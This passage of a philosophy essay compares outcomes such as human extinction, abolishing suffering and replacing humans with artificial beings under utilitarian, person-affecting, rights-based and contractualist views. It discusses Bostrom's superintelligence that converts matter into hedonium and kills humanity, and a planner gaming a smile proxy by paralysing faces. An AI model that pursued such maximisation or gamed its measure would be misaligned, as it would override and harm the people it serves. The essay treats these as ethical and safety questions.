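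A planner who counts only existing people avoids this contradiction, but she ignores the misery of new people along with their happiness. If the twenty artificial beings in gradual replacement had lives of pure agony at (0, 100), she would still rank gradual replacement level with Keep. Most people with person-affecting views therefore make an exception and count miserable new lives against an outcome. None of the new lives in the example is miserable on balance, so this exception would not change her choice.

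### The non-identity problem

A policy that affects future people may also determine who they are, as with climate change, since even a slight delay in conception would probably produce someone else. This complicates any claim by the planner that the policy is bad for them. The non-identity problem is that such a policy can seem wrong because future people fare badly under it, even though they would never have existed without it.

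In one of Parfit's examples, a community uses up its natural resources. People are slightly better off for two centuries, but after that the quality of life is much lower. Nobody alive in the later period can say that conservation would have been better for them, because different people would then have existed. In an example from Gregory Kavka, a couple agree to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave for $50,000. They would not otherwise have had this child, so if its life is still worth living, it is hard to say that they have made it worse off.

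Boonin accepts that such choices are not wrong. He thinks they seem wrong because badly off people have usually been harmed by someone, and we forget that in this case they haven't been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people who fully understand this still think the community should have conserved its resources. That seems a serious problem for Boonin's explanation.

The same problem affects abolition. Pearce prefers genetic methods. Suppose the planner can raise people's mood only by choosing which embryos to implant. The ten existing people would stay at 20, and ten new people at 55 would be born instead of ten different people at 20. A total utilitarian would see an improvement from 400 to 750. A planner who counted only existing people would see no improvement, since their total would be 200 either way. She would have a reason to support abolition only if it helped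 people who are already alive.

Other person-affecting rules count new people but have different problems. Actualists count everyone who actually exists, now or in the future. If the planner carries out sudden replacement, the thirty artificial beings are actual, and replacement ranks best, at 2,700. If she carries out abolition, those beings never exist, and abolition ranks best. So whichever of the two she carries out, actualists will judge it best.

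Under another rule, she should minimise harm, measured by how far each person who exists in an outcome falls short of the best life that person could have had. Abolition scores zero, the best possible result, because nobody in that outcome could have had a better life. Under Keep, the ten existing people fall short by 350 in total. The ten new humans fall short by another 350 if they are the same people who would have lived after abolition, but by nothing if they are different people. The non-identity problem therefore arises again. Creating a very happy child who could have been slightly happier also counts as a harm under this rule, while not creating her does not.

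David Heyd avoids these calculations by holding that we cannot compare outcomes unless they contain the same people. The planner could then rank Keep against abolition if both would involve the same ten new humans, but she could not rank either against replacement. She could not even say that adding one person would make things worse if it turned everyone else's life from bliss into hell.

A more promising approach is to count everyone but give extra weight to people who already exist, as McMahan does. If their welfare counts about 3.9 times as much as that of new people, abolition and sudden replacement are equally good, and at any higher weight abolition is better. A planner who takes this approach can still prefer a better-off future generation to a worse-off one, so she can explain what is wrong with using up natural resources. But she has to justify a weight of 4 rather than 2, and the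 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises philosophers who combine the two concerns for not specifying how to balance them.

### What depends on the numbers

Sudden replacement has a higher total than abolition only because it creates so many artificial beings. With twelve of them instead of thirty, its total would be 1,080, just below abolition's 1,100. Its expected total would also be 1,080 if there were a 40 per cent chance that the thirty beings were conscious. Gradual replacement would have the same total as abolition if it created ten artificial beings instead of twenty.

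The exact values of *k*, *c* and *w* at which the planner changes her mind depend just as much on the invented scores. Other results follow from the rule she uses. If she counts only existing people, and abolition makes them better off than any other outcome does, she will choose abolition whatever the successors are like. If she wants only to minimise suffering, she will choose extinction whenever every other outcome contains some suffering.

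The choice also depends on which outcomes are available. The planner might relieve the ten existing people of most of their suffering and let them live out their lives without having children. Because this creates nobody, it would score 550 at every critical level. It would beat all five original outcomes once *c* was above 72.5, and a planner with a critical level that high would then have no reason to kill anyone. The planner might instead relieve the ten people and create twenty artificial beings to follow them. With no critical level, this would score 2,350, which is more than gradual replacement but 350 less than killing the ten and creating thirty.

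## Whether the highest-scoring outcome must be brought about

Even after the planner has settled every detail of her measure, she can accept that killing the ten people and creating thirty artificial beings scores 350 more than relieving the ten and creating twenty. She can still think the killing is wrong. Anyone who believes in rights will agree with her, and so will some people who think that only outcomes matter but that we needn't always choose the best one.

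### Rights and consent

The planner might try to build a right not to be killed into the measure by subtracting 40 for each killing. Sudden replacement would then score 2,300, just below the 2,350 for sparing them. But adding one more artificial being at 90 would make replacement score higher again. The measure would also require her to kill ten people if that were the only way to stop someone else from killing eleven. A constraint like the one McMahan accepts limits what she may do whatever the scores are, so it forbids her to kill the ten in both cases.

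People can waive such rights. If all ten understood the plan and freely agreed to die, killing them would not violate their right not to be killed. A convinced total utilitarian ought to volunteer, but hardly anyone would agree, so requiring consent rules out sudden replacement in practice.

A voluntary end to procreation kills nobody, and couples who decide against having children do not usually need their neighbours' permission, even if the neighbours will be lonelier in old age. The same is true of couples who freely choose artificial children. But a planner who secretly sterilised people would violate their rights. Requiring consent would therefore permit humanity to die out, with or without successors, but a determined minority could prevent this by continuing to have children. Shiller's ban on force would also allow them to prevent it.

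Adults can also consent to abolition, or to life in an experience machine. A planner who put a mood-raising drug in the water supply would alter people without their consent, even if they were delighted afterwards. Their delight would be poor evidence that they would have agreed, since the drug might have changed the preferences they used to judge it.

Consent is harder to apply to children, because Pearce would rather act before birth, when there is nobody to ask. If the lack of consent made it wrong to raise a child's set-point for mood, it would seem also to make it wrong to leave the set-point to chance, or to have the child at all. Benatar might accept that conclusion, but anyone who rejects it needs a different standard for children, perhaps that parents may make changes the child will probably be glad of and could later reverse. Most people would be glad of a cheerful temperament,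 but whether they could reverse it depends on the technology.

Few people think rights are absolute. If a large enough benefit could override the right not to be killed, successors with a million times our welfare might provide it. A defender of rights can answer that killing can be justified only to prevent serious harm, never to create extra happiness. This seems plausible and fits Knutsson's point about killing to prevent something worse. But preventing enough future suffering might then justify killing everyone, so such a right protects people better against replacement than against extinction.

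### Permissions and good enough outcomes

Most of us think a woman may keep both her kidneys even if giving one away would do more good. The ten humans could similarly refuse to die for happier beings. If Williams was right about loyalty to humanity, they could also favour their own kind. But a permission to refuse does not forbid anyone else from imposing the sacrifice. An alien planner, who has no human loyalties, could permissibly bring about any of the four outcomes unless the ten also had rights against her.

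The permission to refuse a sacrifice is also weaker when the sacrifice is small. Under Shiller's plan, the ten would live out their lives and give up only the prospect of human successors. A permission to avoid large sacrifices might not cover that, though some people who hope for grandchildren would consider it a large sacrifice.

A satisficing planner looks for an outcome that is good enough. If 1,000 is enough, she may choose abolition, which scores 1,100, without seeking a higher score. She may not choose extinction, which scores 0, or the status quo, which scores 400. But she may still choose either kind of replacement, so satisficing permits the killing that rights forbid. She may also choose a world of simulated pleasure if its score is high enough. The measure doesn't determine where she should set the standard, and a standard of 300 would let her leave everything as it is.

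Satisficing is also hard to defend when doing better requires no sacrifice. If the planner could raise 1,100 to 1,500 by pressing another button, it would be perverse not to press it. If she replies that people may settle for less only when doing more requires a sacrifice, then the size of the sacrifice determines what she may do, and the figure of 1,000 is irrelevant.

### What contractualists can object to

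Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They compare individual people's complaints instead of adding up welfare. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

1. Millions of possible people would never live.
2. Civilisation and rational life would come to an end.
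3. People alive at the time would suffer or die.
4. Some of them would be psychologically traumatised.

She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. This makes sense if only people who exist at some time can have complaints, and if the loss of civilisation matters to a contractualist only because of how it affects those people.

On this view, sudden replacement is wrong because each of the ten could complain about being killed. The thirty artificial beings have no competing complaint, since they never exist if the planner spares the ten, and adding a million more of them would make no difference. If people voluntarily stopped having children and this distressed nobody, nobody would be wronged. If it would devastate people, as Scheffler expects in his infertility case, they would have a complaint, but the planner would have to weigh it against the complaints of people she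 forced to have children. Abolition and the machine are wrong only if someone has a strong enough complaint, for instance about being altered against her will.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object that Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, who has argued for a similar conclusion, both assume that merely possible people have no claim to exist. If possible people have such claims, contractualists have a further objection to extinction. But possible artificial beings would presumably have claims too. One who would live at a welfare level of 90 seems to lose more by never existing than a possible human who would live at 20, so dropping the assumption might help the case for replacement more than the case for keeping humans. This holds only if never existing can be a loss, and Bykvist and Campbell's reply to Persson casts doubt on that.

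### Hedonium and the reserved galaxy

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asks what might happen if programmers told a superintelligent machine to do whatever is morally right. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the right action is always the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine might then turn all the matter it could reach into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so we would probably all die.

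Bostrom would rather set aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years. That would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium. He admits that anyone with this preference does not put acting permissibly above everything else, but he thinks they can still place great weight on morality.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). He points out that the other galaxies are the same either way, so the choice affects only the Milky Way. The preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings where there could have been 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, giving up that much pleasure would be far worse than anything people have ever done. He compares Bostrom's appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still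 alive. Häggström shares the preference for the preserve and isn't sure what he would do. His only objection is that choosing it is inconsistent with placing great weight on morality.

He seems right that a total utilitarian cannot be satisfied with a large fraction. We would normally say that a billionaire who gave away all but a penny cared about charity, but we wouldn't say so if the penny could have saved more people than have ever lived. The comparison with murder is less fair on most moral views, because a murder has a victim, whereas nobody is deprived if the hedonium never exists. But hedonistic utilitarians do not recognise that difference, and Bostrom's case assumes they are right.

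In a later paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström considers whether anyone would get to make this choice. A superintelligent machine would adopt the true morality by itself only if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and if learning them compelled it to act on them. Häggström is sceptical that all three conditions hold. If they did and hedonistic utilitarianism were true, building the machine would doom us whatever its designers wanted. If hedonistic utilitarianism were true but the machine did not adopt it automatically, the designers might have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. He calls the reserved galaxy an "astonishing compromise" and does not resolve the dilemma.

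The reserved galaxy would be even harder to justify if our lives were bad. In 2014 Häggström also imagined a hedonist machine which, much like Metzinger's, concludes that every sentient being's life contains more suffering than pleasure. It would try to exterminate all sentient life. If it spared the reserved galaxy, all the remaining suffering would be there.

### Being unsure which theory is true

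Nobody switching on the machine could be certain that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) show that the result then depends on how she combines the theories she finds plausible. Their essay *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the *Better Futures* series from the research group Forethought, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They imagine scoring this future on three kinds of utilitarianism, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1.

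If there is no limit to how good a future can be, the common-sense utopia scores only 0.0001, because a civilisation spread across the universe could contain so much more. If there is an upper limit, the utopia scores 0.8, whether or not there is also a lower limit. Someone who thought these three theories equally likely could average the scores to get about 0.53, and would then choose the common-sense utopia over an even chance of the best future or extinction.

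But this average treats the difference between extinction and the best future as equally important under all three theories, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider arbitrary. They compare a cautious plan, with a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, and an ambitious plan, with a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If she averages as before, the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction. If she instead works out a common scale by comparing the theories in pairs, it is far better than the cautious plan. Moral uncertainty therefore does not reliably protect humans, because a theory she thinks unlikely can determine which plan she chooses if its stakes are large enough.

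The planner could avoid comparing the stakes by dividing resources in proportion to her confidence in each view. Suppose she were 99 per cent confident that everything should become hedonium and 1 per cent confident that human civilisation should continue. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so humans would get 200 million of them. A hedonist will object that she is giving up a great deal of pleasure for a view she thinks is almost certainly false. But she may refuse to stake everything on a theory she could be wrong about. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse says one can think that the plan with the most expected value is not the right plan.

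### Compromise between people

People who disagree may have better reasons to compromise than one person who is unsure. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a hypothetical dispute between animal welfarists, who want fewer suffering wild animals, and deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature. If each side has an even chance of a victory worth 100, each has an expected value of 50. But if the welfarists removed 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, both sides might get 60 for certain.

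Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a similar bargain over galaxies. People with common-sense values would get the Milky Way, total utilitarians would get the rest, and each group would have nearly everything it wanted. This bargain gives a utilitarian a better reason to accept the preserve than Bostrom's fractions do, because she gives up one galaxy in return for the cooperation of people who might otherwise stop her from getting any. That reason holds only while those people can stop her, so Häggström's programmer, who writes the last lines of code alone, has little to gain from bargaining. People who want a preserve therefore have reason to secure an agreement before anyone has that much power.

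Bargains are easiest when the two sides want different things. Two groups that each want every galaxy filled with their preferred kind of mind have little to trade, unless some mixture suits both. Hedonists and objective-list theorists, for example, might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Moorhouse thinks a deal may also be possible between people who want the future to stay recognisably human and people who hope for radically different successors. Negative utilitarians would gain little from galaxies of their own, since they would leave them empty and still object to the suffering in everyone else's. They might do better to bargain for safeguards in the inhabited galaxies, much as Gloor suggests.

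Some groups might also threaten to create suffering unless they got their way. Forethought warns that, on views that give suffering great weight, most of the future's value could be lost if even a few of these threats were carried out. A bargain also reflects each party's power, which may have little to do with their moral claims. Digital minds could exist in vast numbers and have no say in the bargain. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* warns that ignoring their interests could be a moral catastrophe, while respecting them naively "could be disastrous for humanity".

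### Small errors under strong optimisation

A planner with nobody to bargain with still has a reason to hesitate, because her measure may be slightly wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, on most plausible theories of value, very few outcomes come close to the best possible one. If value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources people use, coming close requires devoting nearly all available resources to whatever produces the most value. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. If the value of what humanity does has a fairly low upper limit, a smaller civilisation can come close to it. But if good and bad things are also totalled separately, even a tiny proportion of bad lives in a vast civilisation can cancel most of its value. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only a few theories on which a near-best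 outcome is easy to reach, and think those theories have serious problems.

A future that is ideal under one theory of welfare may have almost no value under another. Many objective-list theorists would consider a universe of blissful "happiness machines" with no autonomy nearly worthless, while a hedonist could think that a universe of friendship and achievement wastes most of its resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of the value of the future as several factors multiplied together. If there are five factors, each between 0 and 1, a future that scores 0.9 on four and 0.01 on the fifth has a value below 0.01, although its average score is above 0.7.

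A planner can know exactly what she values and still measure it badly. A machine that maximises happiness needs a definition of happiness, and Bostrom points out that a computer program must ultimately express this definition in mathematical operations and the contents of memory. Even a much simpler goal, such as making paperclips, leaves a lot undecided. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether a machine with that goal should count staples, or clips too small to hold any paper.

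Suppose the planner counts smiles, because in every town she has studied the people who smile more are happier. As long as she can only build parks and shorten working hours, smiles and happiness will probably rise together. With enough power, she could get more smiles by paralysing everyone's facial muscles, an example Petersen takes from Bostrom, or by covering planets with microscopic smiley faces, which he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. The link between smiles and happiness held only for the options she had studied. A weak planner seldom comes across an exception, but a powerful one searches all the options for the one with the most smiles, and that is likely to be one where smiles are easiest to produce and have least to do with happiness.

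The same could happen to a planner who maximised WELLBYs by creating people who always rated their lives 10 out of 10. She could combine their ratings with other evidence, such as their health and what they choose. Petersen thinks that several signals might be harder for a machine to cheat, but the machine would then have to decide how to trade them off. He also expects a superintelligence to learn complex goals by making its aims and beliefs cohere, and argues that this makes ethical behaviour more likely than Bostrom allows. But Petersen acknowledges that someone could coherently try to maximise suffering, so coherence alone may not be enough.

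### Telling a faulty measure from an unwelcome verdict

Hedonium might be a mistake of this kind, or it might be the best outcome on a correct measure. In *Science AMA series*, Bostrom describes a hedonist machine that creates digital minds in states of euphoria. To save resources, it might simulate only the brain's reward circuits and leave out memory and perception. If these circuits felt nothing, the machine would have filled the universe with something worthless by its designers' own standards. If they felt ecstasy and hedonism were true, the machine would have done what its designers asked, even if they disliked the result.

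We can't tell from our disgust at the highest-scoring outcome whether the measure is correct or faulty. Forethought argues that an objectively correct morality, if there is one, would probably strike most people as very weird, so a correct measure might disgust us as much as a faulty one.

One way to judge an outcome is to ask whether it lacks anything the planner wanted. If people smile all day only because their faces are paralysed, the outcome lacks the happiness the planner wanted. Hedonium that really feels ecstasy lacks nothing a hedonist wants. If the designers still object that it contains no friends or music, they have discovered that they cared about more than pleasure. A committed hedonist would call their objection a prejudice, and this test can't settle which of them is right.

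Comparing different kinds of evidence can also expose a faulty measure. If reports, behaviour and brain activity usually agree in people but disagree in a new kind of mind, at least one of them is probably no longer a reliable measure of happiness. But a bare reward circuit makes no reports and has no behaviour to observe, so there would be little to compare.

Another approach is to imagine that the hedonium filled only distant galaxies that nobody else would ever use. Someone who no longer minded had probably been objecting to the killing, so she could keep the measure and add a right not to be killed. Someone who still thought the hedonium worthless, even if it felt ecstasy, would disagree with hedonists about what is good. Someone who worried only that it might feel nothing would not be objecting to hedonism, but would want better evidence about which circuits are conscious.

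Such evidence might take centuries to find, and if the planner had already killed everyone, nobody would be left to act on it. Gradual replacement gives each generation a chance to examine its successors and change its mind, as long as enough humans remain and their successors allow it. But waiting also means that more people will suffer, and Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a society can do great harm by being too afraid of moral mistakes.
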